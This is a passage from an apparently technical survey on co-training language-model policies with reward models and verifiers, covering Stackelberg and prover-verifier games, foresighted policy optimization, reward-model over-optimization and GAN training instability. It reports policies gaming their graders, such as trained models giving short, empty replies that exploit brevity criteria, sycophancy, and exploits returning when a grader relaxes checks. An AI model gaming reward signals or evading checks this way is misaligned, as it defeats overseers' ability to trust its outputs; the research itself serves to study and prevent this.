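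Anil and colleagues then tested whether the result was sound by freezing the verifier and attacking it, both by training the prover further and by directly optimizing the messages. In one task, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image while seeing only part of it, and the prover could advise it where to look. The frozen verifier's yes answers were all correct against the stronger prover and 99% correct against optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was never right under either attack. The researchers note that their attacks may have missed convincing false proofs.

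*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves the corresponding theorem for a verifier that faces a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one that argues for wrong solutions. The verifier-led equilibrium is again necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness, but training alternates between the verifier and the provers in rounds.

Both theorems rely on Truth because the verifier learns from correct labels, so they would not help the labellers in the translation example who can't read Finnish.

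### Who leads when the grader is a reward model

Researchers have modeled RLHF as a Stackelberg game with either the policy or the reward model as leader. STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) explains that the method searches for the equilibrium by nesting one optimization inside the other. Gauthier and colleagues regard this as the natural order because the policy's answers become the reward model's training data. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also let the policy lead, but their follower is the worst distribution of preferences within a given distance of the observed one. They prove an upper bound on the policy's regret that shrinks with that distance. Their method protects against noisy labels, a different problem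 from a policy that searches for a grader's mistakes.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, reverse the order. The reward designer leads by choosing the reward's parameters ν, and the policy follows by maximizing that reward:

max over ν of G(ν, θ*(ν)), where θ*(ν) maximizes the expected reward r_ν

Here θ*(ν) is the parameters of the best policy under that reward, and G measures how well that policy serves the designer. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that changing the reward changes the policy, and therefore the behaviour people compare, and they include this effect in their gradient. Earlier RLHF methods fit the reward model to comparisons as if the data were independent of the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, takes several policy steps to approximate θ*(ν) and then one reward step.

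On simulated robots that walk, open doors and press buttons, A-PARL came close to the performance of a policy trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. In a visual comparison, its robot opened the door where the baseline's robot got stuck. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some human-like mistakes added, so these experiments don't test what happens when the labels miss an exploit.

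The theory makes the strong assumptions that each reward has a single best policy and that the algorithm has exact derivatives. Even then, it shows convergence only to a point where the designer's objective is locally flat. The objective may also be a poor defence against exploits. In the RLHF version, G measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between the policy's own attempts. A designer could in principle raise G by steering the policy toward behaviour that makes those choices easy to predict, whether or not the behaviour is good.

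Computing the policy's response takes a lot of computation because it involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives. Penalty methods for bilevel reinforcement learning, in which one optimization problem is nested inside another, avoid this inversion. They let the policy fall short of its best response and add a growing penalty for the shortfall, which merges the two problems into one. Gauthier and colleagues credit Shen and colleagues with the first such method proven to converge, and note that it too makes the policy the follower. The method still has to solve the inner problem approximately at every outer step.

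### Two policies under one fixed grader

Some work with "Nash" or "Stackelberg" in its title describes a different game. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, both players are policies. A fixed preference model gives the probability p that people prefer one answer to another, and the method looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

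max over π, min over π′ of p(π beats π′)

with KL penalties on both sides. The aim is to handle preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single score can express this. The Nash solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

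*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the same game sequential. The leader writes an answer, and the follower sees it and tries to write a better one. In the example, the follower always gives the answer that beats the previous one. A user who likes A best is certain to see it within three turns of the Stackelberg pair, but has only a 70% chance of seeing it within three draws from the Nash policy.

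Their algorithm, StackelbergGDA, moves the leader's policy up the gradient of the objective and the follower's policy down it, with larger steps for the follower. The ratio of the two step sizes is κ. When both policies are tables of probabilities, known results guarantee that the average of the policies visited approaches the equilibrium, but not that the latest policy does. For language models, Pásztor and colleagues use one network with two prompts. The follower's prompt includes the leader's answer and a request to improve it. Here κ is a weight on the follower's part of a shared loss. Because the two roles share all their parameters, neither can stay fixed while the other adapts.

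One experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with the method and compared it with Nash-MD-PG, a Nash learning algorithm. The leader's first answers roughly tied with the Nash policy's, winning 50.3% of the time. The follower's revisions beat the Nash policy's answers 59.4% of the time and its own leader's 60.5%. The preference model that trained the policies also produced these scores, so they are proxy rewards. In a larger run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate on a separate benchmark with a GPT-4 judge rose from 8.8% to 35% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. But on a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, the follower scored 61.9%, below the 67.5% of the model it started from.

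The experiments that varied κ show that an equilibrium between two policies doesn't establish that the grader scoring them is sound. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, raising κ from 1 to 5 lifted the follower's validation score from 78.4% to 80.6% and lowered the leader's from 76.1% to 72.3%. At κ = 10, both scores were lower than at 5. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, κ = 1 gave by far the best scores, about 85% for both roles. Pásztor and colleagues found that the answers were short, empty replies that asked every user for more detail. Two of the preference model's five criteria favoured brevity and simplicity, and the policies had exploited them.

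### Whether a grader can commit

The grader-led game best fits the goal of co-training, because a robust reward is by definition one that holds up when a strong optimizer trains against a fixed grader. The policy-led game better describes iterative RLHF as developers run it. At its equilibrium, the grader suits the current policy, and in the inspection game that grader checks nothing.

To lead well, a grader needs a good estimate of how the policy will respond. The 41% rule works only while honest work earns 0.6. If the tasks get harder and honest work earns 0.5, exploits earn more again and the policy uses them every time. A cautious developer can leave some margin by checking 60% of answers. This lowers the developer's payoff by 0.06, less than the Nash loss of 0.1, and deters exploits as long as honest work earns more than 0.4. The margin needed depends on how well the developer can predict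 what future policies will find hard, and stronger policies may find exploits that pass a check.

A learned grader has trouble keeping to any such rate. Its training lowers its loss on recent data, and after a long run of honest answers, the checks in that data use resources and catch nothing. Each update therefore makes the grader a little more lenient, which is the drift that brought the exploits back in the inspection game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that a player can correctly treat the others as part of a fixed environment if they are frozen, but not if they are learning too. The justification for using a policy optimizer that works well against a fixed verifier therefore no longer holds once the verifier starts to learn.

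The developer can make part of the commitment for the grader. A program outside the training loop can choose answers for checking at random and at a fixed rate, which updates to the grader cannot lower. The grader still has to learn what a check should look for, and in that respect it remains a follower, responding to the policy.

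## How a policy changes the reward model that judges it

When the policy led the inspection game, the grader stopped checking. The policy also leads in iterative RLHF, but Gauthier and colleagues conclude that leading would make it behave better there if its updates fully accounted for parameter steering, the policy's influence on the reward model's future parameters.

### The two parts of the policy's gradient

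Their starting point is one optimization nested inside another:

max over θ of F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) minimizes L(θ, φ)

The policy has parameters θ, and the reward model has parameters φ. J is the average score the reward model gives the policy's answers, minus a KL penalty. L is the reward model's error on those answers, plus a term that keeps φ from growing too large. Because the policy generates the reward model's training data, changing θ also changes φ*, the reward model's parameters after retraining.

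Like the leader's total derivative in Fiez and colleagues' procedure, the slope of F has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The first part is the standard policy gradient. The second is the parameter-steering term, which affects the policy's score through the retrained reward model. A policy is far-sighted if its updates include both parts, and short-sighted if they use only the standard gradient.

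To make the steering term easier to interpret, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a tool from statistics. The influence of a training example is the direction and distance that the fitted parameters would move if that example counted slightly more. They prove that the steering term has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, with a different reward for each answer. Adding the two parts gives an effective reward:

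r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the retrained reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and I(x, y) is that answer's influence on the reward model. The vector ḡ is the direction of change in the reward model's parameters that would raise the policy's average score fastest. An answer therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it raises the policy's average score, and a penalty if it lowers that score.

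### How short-sighted training goes wrong

A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, and the standard gradient raises both because it can't separate them. The policy therefore drifts toward answers that the reward model overrates, which tend to be unlike anything in its training data. Retraining the reward model on correct labels lowers the scores of those answers, but by then the policy has already changed, and its next updates can lead it to other answers that the reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

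They also solve a simple case exactly, in which training converges to the wrong answer. An answer is a point y, and the reward model scores it as a weighted sum w·y. The policy maximizes this score minus (β/2)‖y‖², which stands in for the KL penalty. Its short-sighted best response is y = w/β, which points in the same direction as w. Retraining on that one answer can make w longer or shorter but cannot turn it, so the policy and reward model both stay on the line set by the reward model's random initial weights. The true reward has a single peak, which almost certainly lies off that line.

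If the learning steps are small and the true reward along the line is high enough, the policy settles past the best point on the line. Ignoring weight decay, the reward model's score there equals the true reward, so training on the labels doesn't correct the model further. The policy therefore settles at the wrong point in this example even though Truth and Settling both hold.

In a simulated version with 50 dimensions, only three of which affected the true reward, the standard policy increasingly exploited the other 47, and its true reward fell.

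### Why foresight helps here and hurts in the inspection game

In the linear example, a reward model that fully retrains on answer y scores y at its true reward. A policy that maximizes its score after retraining therefore maximizes the true reward minus the distance penalty.

The same reasoning applies when the labels are numbers and the reward model minimizes squared error. If the model includes an adjustable constant with no penalty, its errors average zero over the policy's answers, as in any regression with an intercept. After retraining on those answers, the policy's average score equals its average true reward, so exploits no longer inflate the average, even if many individual scores are wrong.

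The inspection game ends differently because its grader's objective includes a penalty for every check, so the policy can keep exploits rare enough that the penalty outweighs the benefit of checking. A reward model's loss has no such penalty and falls only as the scores approach the labels. But the developer does pay for labels. If the developer buys fewer of them whenever recent answers look good, the developer and reward model together have the inspection grader's objective again, and a far-sighted policy could take advantage of that.

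The argument also depends on Truth. If labelers can't read Finnish, a far-sighted policy that maximizes their approval still invents letters. Training the reward model on comparisons weakens the argument too, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. The errors then need not average zero, so a policy might gain by raising all scores together. Gauthier and colleagues don't prove that far-sighted training reaches the true optimum in general. They describe sycophancy as "an optimal strategy" for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that foresight corrects itself.

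### Foresighted policy optimization

Computing an exact influence involves the same costly matrix inversion that penalty methods avoid. Foresighted policy optimization, or FPO, is a cheaper approximation. It leaves out the matrix and counts only an answer's effect on its own score. For numerical labels, the corrected reward is

r − γ(r − U)‖∇r‖²

where U is the true reward, γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training moves that answer's score. Overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

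The formula requires U, which the developer lacks. If γ‖∇r‖² equals 1, the corrected reward is U itself, and a developer who could compute U for every answer would not need a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore add a version called lookahead that doesn't need U. It replaces the correction with the change in the answer's score between the two latest versions of the reward model. If the score has just fallen, the reward model was probably overrating the answer, so lookahead penalizes the policy. For comparisons, lookahead uses the change in the gap between two answers' scores.

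### What the experiments show

The first main experiment is a ten-dimensional simulation with one peak in the true reward and a small neural network as the reward model. It ran for 4,000 rounds, with 15 policy steps in each. The standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it, and the pattern held across five random seeds. But FPO used the oracle-aware formula, so its policy received information about the true reward at every step. The comparison can't separate the benefit of foresight from that of this information.

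The other main experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. Standard RLHF picked the answer with the highest score, and FPO picked the one with the highest corrected score. The policy then trained to make the chosen answer more likely, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and one from the oracle. Afterwards, the models answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers blind.

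| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-aware FPO against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Oracle-aware FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The oracle-aware result has the same problem as the simulation. Its selection rule used the oracle's judgments of all eight candidates, while standard RLHF received a judgment only on the answer it had already picked.

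The choice of oracle also makes the result harder to interpret. The oracle was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that scored an answer by the probability it assigned to the text. The policy started out as the same model, so "human preference" in this experiment meant similarity to what the policy would have written before training. The correction may therefore have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy near its starting point. The comparisons don't include the untrained model, which could have tested this. The judge's instructions also penalised confident falsehoods, which favours caution, and the oracle-aware policy was sometimes too cautious. Asked to complete the name of a Gulf federation that begins with "United", it replied that it had no information, while the standard policy named the United Arab Emirates.

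Lookahead is the fairer test because it used no extra labels, but its advantage is small. The p-value is 0.029 with a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 with a two-sided test. Each method also had only one training run. The estimate worked well, matching the oracle in 92.7% of cases on whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer.

### The assumption about the reward model's loss

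The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Otherwise, retraining may not lead to a unique reward model, and the derivative dφ*/dθ may not exist. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) gives the same reason for avoiding such derivatives when the policy is the follower, since a policy's expected reward isn't a convex function of its parameters either.

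Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption at 81 points in the ten-dimensional simulation, and it failed at all of them. They also found that FPO's approximate correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the approximation, but the exact formula relies on the assumption that failed.

The language-model experiment comes closer to satisfying it because only the reward model's last layer was trained, which makes the problem a form of logistic regression with a convex loss. But this limits what the reward model can learn. In the simulation, widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the collapse under standard training. Training the small reward model on every past sample also brought the standard policy close to the optimum, though using only the latest 500 did not reliably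 help.

### Retraining without foresight

Other experiments suggest that ordinary retraining can work well when the reward model keeps its old data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of short-sighted training on a 410-million-parameter policy, using labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Under the first round's reward model, policies that moved far from their starting point fell to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, such policies kept positive scores, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. The gains slowed after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained under every design.

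The best design trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its original version every round. Because each round tested the latest reward model against a fresh policy, the narrowing gap is evidence that the reward model itself became more robust, at least against policies of that size. Policies that continued from the previous round did worse and rarely recovered once they had over-optimized.

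Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain over-optimization without any steering by the policy. A reward model too limited to match human preferences everywhere fits them best on answers like those in its training data. As the policy's answers move away from that data, the fit gets worse, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. To correct for this, the researchers retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy is likely to write. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with no new labels.

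Reweighting probably accounts for only part of that gain, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also had to flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which brings even very large ratios close to 1.

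Frequent updates can also succeed. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports faster training and higher true reward when the reward model keeps adapting to the current policy's answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 prompts, using simulated human choices. With earlier methods of this kind, performance collapses after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each answer. The signals for the two answers in a pair would otherwise cancel out, so the constant makes the sampled answers slightly more likely on balance. When they also used a method for choosing informative comparisons, fewer than 20,000 choices matched the performance that training on a fixed dataset reached with 200,000. The constant doesn't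 account for the policy's effect on the reward model, so the collapse may have a different cause from the one Gauthier and colleagues describe.

A feedback loop can fail even without a reward model. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study methods that train the policy directly on comparisons between its own answers. Each update raises an answer's probability according to how often it beats the answers sampled alongside it, so which answers count as strong depends on what the policy currently tends to produce. They prove that if the updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy, cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) can make training oscillate indefinitely. When people's preferences form a consistent ranking, the same settings can concentrate the policy on a few extreme answers.

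## Why two-sided training cycles or diverges, and what GANs show

In the methods that Chen and colleagues studied, training could oscillate because people's preferences were circular. When two learners train against each other, training can oscillate even if each has a simple, consistent objective. In the smallest example, each learner adjusts a single number.

### The game xy

One player chooses x to make the product xy as small as possible, and the other chooses y to make it as large as possible. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, they move to

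x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding the two equations cancels the cross terms and leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each joint step points at a right angle to the line back to the equilibrium, so it runs along the tangent of a circle and ends slightly outside it. With steps of size 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 each time, so after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times larger. Smaller steps only slow the drift. A thousand steps of size 0.01 take the players about as far around the equilibrium and leave them 5% farther out than they started. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that simultaneous steps of any size diverge in bilinear games such as xy.

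The inspection game has the same dynamics. Let x and y be the exploit and checking rates minus their equilibrium values of 10% and 40%. The slopes given earlier, 0.4 − c and e − 0.1, are then −y and x. Neither rate can fall below zero, so the spiral can't grow forever, but training still doesn't settle. With steps of size 0.1, it ends up in a loop where exploits move between zero and about 22% of answers, and checks between about 29% and 53%.

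If the players instead take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy never changes. This keeps the players on an ellipse around the equilibrium, which is nearly a circle at a step size of 0.1. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that alternating steps stay bounded in this game and never converge. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) shows that alternating players with opposed interests cycle in this way more generally.

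The average of the points on the alternating path approaches the equilibrium, although with simultaneous steps even the average diverges. A developer could use this by saving old graders and picking one at random for each answer. In the translation example, that would mean checking a random half of each letter. Averaging neural network parameters is less promising, and *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) notes that for GANs it produces nonsensical models.

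### Why regularized learners keep coming back

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove a much broader version of this result in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017). Each player has a finite list of options and keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far. The player chooses the mixture of options that maximizes the mixture's average total minus a regularization term, which keeps the mixture from jumping to a single option. Different regularization terms give different well-known learning rules, including a form of gradient ascent.

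The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which each player uses every option. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often, whatever regularization each player uses.

The proof first shows that a generalized distance from the equilibrium stays constant, as x² + y² does in the xy game when the steps are very small. It also shows that the learning rule preserves volume in the space of accumulated scores, because an option's earnings depend on the opponent's mixture and not on the player's own. A cloud of nearby starting points therefore can't shrink to a single point. Motion that stays in a bounded region and preserves volume must keep returning close to where it started, by a theorem of Poincaré's.

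If no equilibrium uses every option, the options that none of them use die out and play cycles among the rest. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player sticks to one option. The inspection game doesn't meet this condition, because both players have to mix. The theorem covers the inspection game even though it isn't zero-sum, because these learners respond only to differences between their own options' payoffs, and those differences match a zero-sum game's.

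Cycling players still do very well on a common measure of learning, the average amount by which a player falls short of its best fixed choice in hindsight. That average shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, so a developer who monitored only it couldn't tell whether a pair had settled or was still cycling. The theorem assumes continuous time and exact payoffs. In the xy game, finite simultaneous steps can make the cycling worse by adding an outward drift.

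### A GAN with one parameter per player

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to almost the same game. Every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, where a higher score means x is more likely to be generated. The generator minimizes and the discriminator maximizes f(ψθ) plus a constant, where f is an increasing function. Near the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0, this is the xy game on a different scale.

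Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps move this GAN away from the equilibrium at every learning rate. With alternating steps, it circled without converging in their experiments, and updating the two players at different rates didn't help.

When the generator's output lies to one side of the real data at 0, the discriminator's slope grows and pushes the output back. The slope is steepest just as the output reaches 0, so the output overshoots, and the slope has to reverse before the output can return. Even a generator that starts at 0 may not stay there. Real and generated points then coincide, so every slope fits the data equally well, and the discriminator's training doesn't remove a leftover slope, which pushes the generator away.

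The example represents data that lie on a thin surface inside a larger space, as natural images seem to. Earlier work had proved convergence near the equilibrium, under some assumptions, for data that fill the space.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether GANs on real images rotate too. They drew a straight line through parameter space from an early state of the networks to a late one and measured the direction of the joint update at points along it. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the updates rotated substantially around the point where training settled.

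At that point, the generator could still have lowered its loss if the discriminator had been frozen. Training was stable only because the discriminator kept updating. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays in the middle of a saddle because the saddle is spinning. Similarly, training a policy and a grader against each other could look stable and produce good work, but end with a grader that a policy can exploit as soon as the developer freezes it.

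### Failures in GAN training

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) give a clear example of oscillation in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, where they trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put most of its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the circle without covering all eight at once. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) reproduces this with a simpler model, in which a set of freely moving points replaces the generator network. In some settings the points spread out over all eight clusters, and in others they stay together and move from cluster to cluster indefinitely.

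Mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output, is closely related. Metz and colleagues measured it on images made of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, standard training produced about 31 of them. Against a fixed discriminator, the best generator always outputs the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real, so each ordinary update pushes the generator toward collapse.

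Their remedy, called unrolling, computes the generator's gradient through several future updates of the discriminator. It resembles the steering term in Gauthier and colleagues' far-sighted policy. Ten unrolled steps raised coverage to about 327 combinations, and from about 628 to 817 when the discriminator was half the generator's size.

A discriminator can also become too accurate to give the generator a useful gradient. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) froze a generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images were very good. After 4,000 updates, the gradient it passed to the generator had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

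Arjovsky and Bottou argue that real and generated images lie on thin surfaces that barely overlap. A discriminator can then separate them perfectly while its score stays flat on each surface, so the generator has no gradient to learn from. A common alternative loss avoids the vanishing gradient, but in the same experiment its gradients became large and noisy, and the updates made the images worse.

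### How GAN training became workable

One improvement was the gradient penalty, which penalizes the discriminator for being steep. In Mescheder and colleagues' small example, it adds (γ/2)ψ² to the discriminator's loss, where γ sets the penalty's strength. In the xy game, the same penalty changes y's update to y′ = y + η(x − γy). With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the distance from equilibrium falls to around 1% of its starting value in 100 simultaneous steps, instead of growing by 64% as it did without the penalty.

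For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalizing the discriminator's slope on either real or generated data makes training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The proof assumes the generator can reproduce the real data exactly. The penalty has to pull the slope toward zero. WGAN-GP, a popular method that pulls it toward one, doesn't converge on the small example.

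The other improvement, proposed in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), is to score the difference between a real image and a generated one. A classic discriminator scores each image separately, so the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. In the version of the new method that pairs real images with generated ones, a generated image has to look real next to each real image, which discourages the generator from ignoring parts of the data.

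In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) combined the relativistic loss with gradient penalties. They prove that training with the relativistic loss alone doesn't always converge, but that it converges near the equilibrium with a gradient penalty on either real or generated images. In practice, training with a penalty on real images alone still diverged early, because the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. The proof doesn't cover this stage of training, when the generator is still far from the real data.

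With penalties on both real and generated images, training was stable. The model then generated 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations when trained with the classic loss, and all of them with the relativistic loss. With a modern network design, the method also outperformed StyleGAN2, a standard image generator, on 256-pixel faces, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of real and generated images as an image classifier represents them, and lower is better. Huang and colleagues haven't tested the method on text-to-image generation or high-resolution versions of ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs.

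Much of the earlier progress came from tuning. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven GAN losses on one architecture, trying up to 100 combinations of settings for each. With enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a loss from the original GAN paper. All were very sensitive to their settings. When the researchers retrained the best configurations 50 times from different random starting points, some failed in up to 20% of runs. *Mind the (optimality) Gap* (2023), a study of more than 25,000 trained GANs, found that many papers report a single run with hand-picked settings.

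Tuning on this scale was possible because researchers could use FID to tell which runs had worked. FID's reference images came from outside the contest between generator and discriminator. A developer who co-trains a policy and a grader needs a similar outside measure of true reward.

### What carries over to a policy and its grader

A GAN's discriminator always trains on correct labels, because the training program knows which images came from the dataset and which from the generator. A grader's labels come from fallible judges and can be wrong, so graders are worse off than discriminators.

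Trusted examples can partly fill the gap. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) co-trained a language-model policy with a discriminator that learned to tell the policy's answers from human ones. An answer that passed the verifier earned the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote it, and any other answer earned nothing. On number puzzles with a deliberately flawed verifier, this raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little reward hacking, while training on the verifier alone collapsed into exploiting its flaw. The method depends on exploits looking unlike human work. With the discriminator alone on a bug-fixing task, the policy learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its fixes weren't correct any more often.

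Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use the real world as the reference. A policy looks for behaviour that a simulator misjudges, and the simulator learns from what actually happens. They prove that the simulator's average error over the rounds goes to zero if it learns well by the hindsight measure. But this average includes only each round's simulator against that round's policy, so the last simulator may still have errors that a new policy could exploit.

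Developers also want to keep different things from the two kinds of training. With a GAN, they keep the generator and discard the discriminator. At equilibrium, the discriminator gives real and generated data the same score, so a new generator trained against a frozen copy of it would learn nothing. If the frozen discriminator still scored some images higher than others, the best generator against it would produce only the highest-scoring images, which is the collapse that Metz and colleagues describe. The success of modern GANs is therefore evidence that co-training can produce a good policy, but not that it can produce a robust reward.

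A grader has a less steady target when its labels depend on who wrote the answer. A discriminator like the one Damani and colleagues trained labels the policy's answers as fake even when they are perfect, so its scores become less informative as the policy improves. Labels for quality give a grader a steadier target than a GAN's discriminator has, because a correct answer gets a good label whoever wrote it.

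The grader can still have something like the leftover slope, because honest answers alone don't correct its overrating of an abandoned exploit. A gradient penalty that flattened the grader would weaken both the pull back to that exploit and the incentive to do honest work.

The last difference is that a GAN's generator gets the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change every pixel to look more real, while a language-model policy gets only a score for each answer it samples. Getting only a score helps stability, because the policy has to write an exploit before training can reinforce it, but it makes Search harder.

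Sampled scores also reduce the problem of an overly strong discriminator, because training on them requires only some difference between answers, not a slope. GRPO rescales small differences within a group to a standard size, which amplifies noise if the differences are mostly noise. Damani and colleagues used the discriminator's probability directly as a reward partly because it is bounded, since unbounded rewards can make the policy's updates erratic.

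Learning from samples would add noise to the cycling in the inspection game but wouldn't stop it, because sampled updates follow the exact gradient on average.

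## Update rates, regularization and memory of old exploits

A developer who trains a policy and a grader together has to decide how fast each one learns. If the grader learns too fast, it soon rejects everything the policy writes, and a policy that learns from sampled scores can't tell which of its answers are better. In GRPO, for example, if eight answers all score 0, none is above average, so the update reinforces none of them. If the grader learns too slowly, the policy can find an exploit and fill its answers with it before the scores change. Developers have tried to avoid both problems by setting the two learning rates separately, penalizing sudden changes, changing the update rule, and keeping old exploits in the grader's training data.

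### Letting one side learn faster

Timescale separation means updating one player much faster than the other, so that the fast player stays near its best response. GAN developers were already giving the discriminator extra updates before *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) provided a theory for the practice. The rule gives the discriminator and generator separate learning rates, which both shrink during training. The generator's rate shrinks faster, until it is negligible next to the discriminator's. The generator then changes so slowly that the discriminator has time to learn each new kind of image it produces.

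Heusel and colleagues prove that training under this rule converges, given several assumptions. The gradients must change smoothly, which excludes networks built from the common ReLU unit, whose slope jumps at zero. The parameters must stay bounded. For any fixed generator, the discriminator must settle at a local optimum that shifts smoothly as the generator changes, and the generator must settle when it trains against that shifting optimum. The proof depends most on this last assumption, which already supposes that a well-matched pair would settle. With equal rates, the theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a region around the solution, and that region can be very large.

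The rule finds a resting point for a slow leader and a fast follower. The paper calls this point a local Nash equilibrium, but the assumptions don't guarantee one. The function −x² + 5xy − y², which Jin and colleagues studied, satisfies them near (0, 0) when y has a much higher learning rate than x, but (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium.

The rule requires the ratio of the two rates to grow without limit, and no real training run does this. For fixed ratios in zero-sum games, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) prove in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a strict local minimax point is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold, and that every other resting point is unstable once the ratio is high enough. For Jin and colleagues' function, the threshold is 1. In general the threshold depends on the curvature at the resting point, which a developer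 can't measure before training gets there. The result is also local, so it doesn't show that training from a random start will come near such a point.

In the xy game, timescale separation doesn't help at all. If x takes steps of size a and y takes steps of size b at the same moment, the new positions satisfy

b·x′² + a·y′² = (1 + ab)(b·x² + a·y²)

This weighted distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, whatever the ratio of a to b. The equilibrium of xy is not a strict minimax point, because y has no single best reply when x is 0, so Fiez and Ratliff's theorem doesn't apply.

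A fast grader acts as a follower, and in the inspection game the grader that followed ended up checking nothing. Timescale separation can therefore help with Settling but make Resting place worse, which is another reason for caution if a developer wants a robust reward.

### Pulling both players toward a fixed point

Regularization adds a cost for moving away from some reference point. In the xy game, let each player pay a small penalty that pulls its number toward zero with strength 0.1. With steps of size η, the updates become

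x′ = x − η(y + 0.1x) and y′ = y + η(x − 0.1y)

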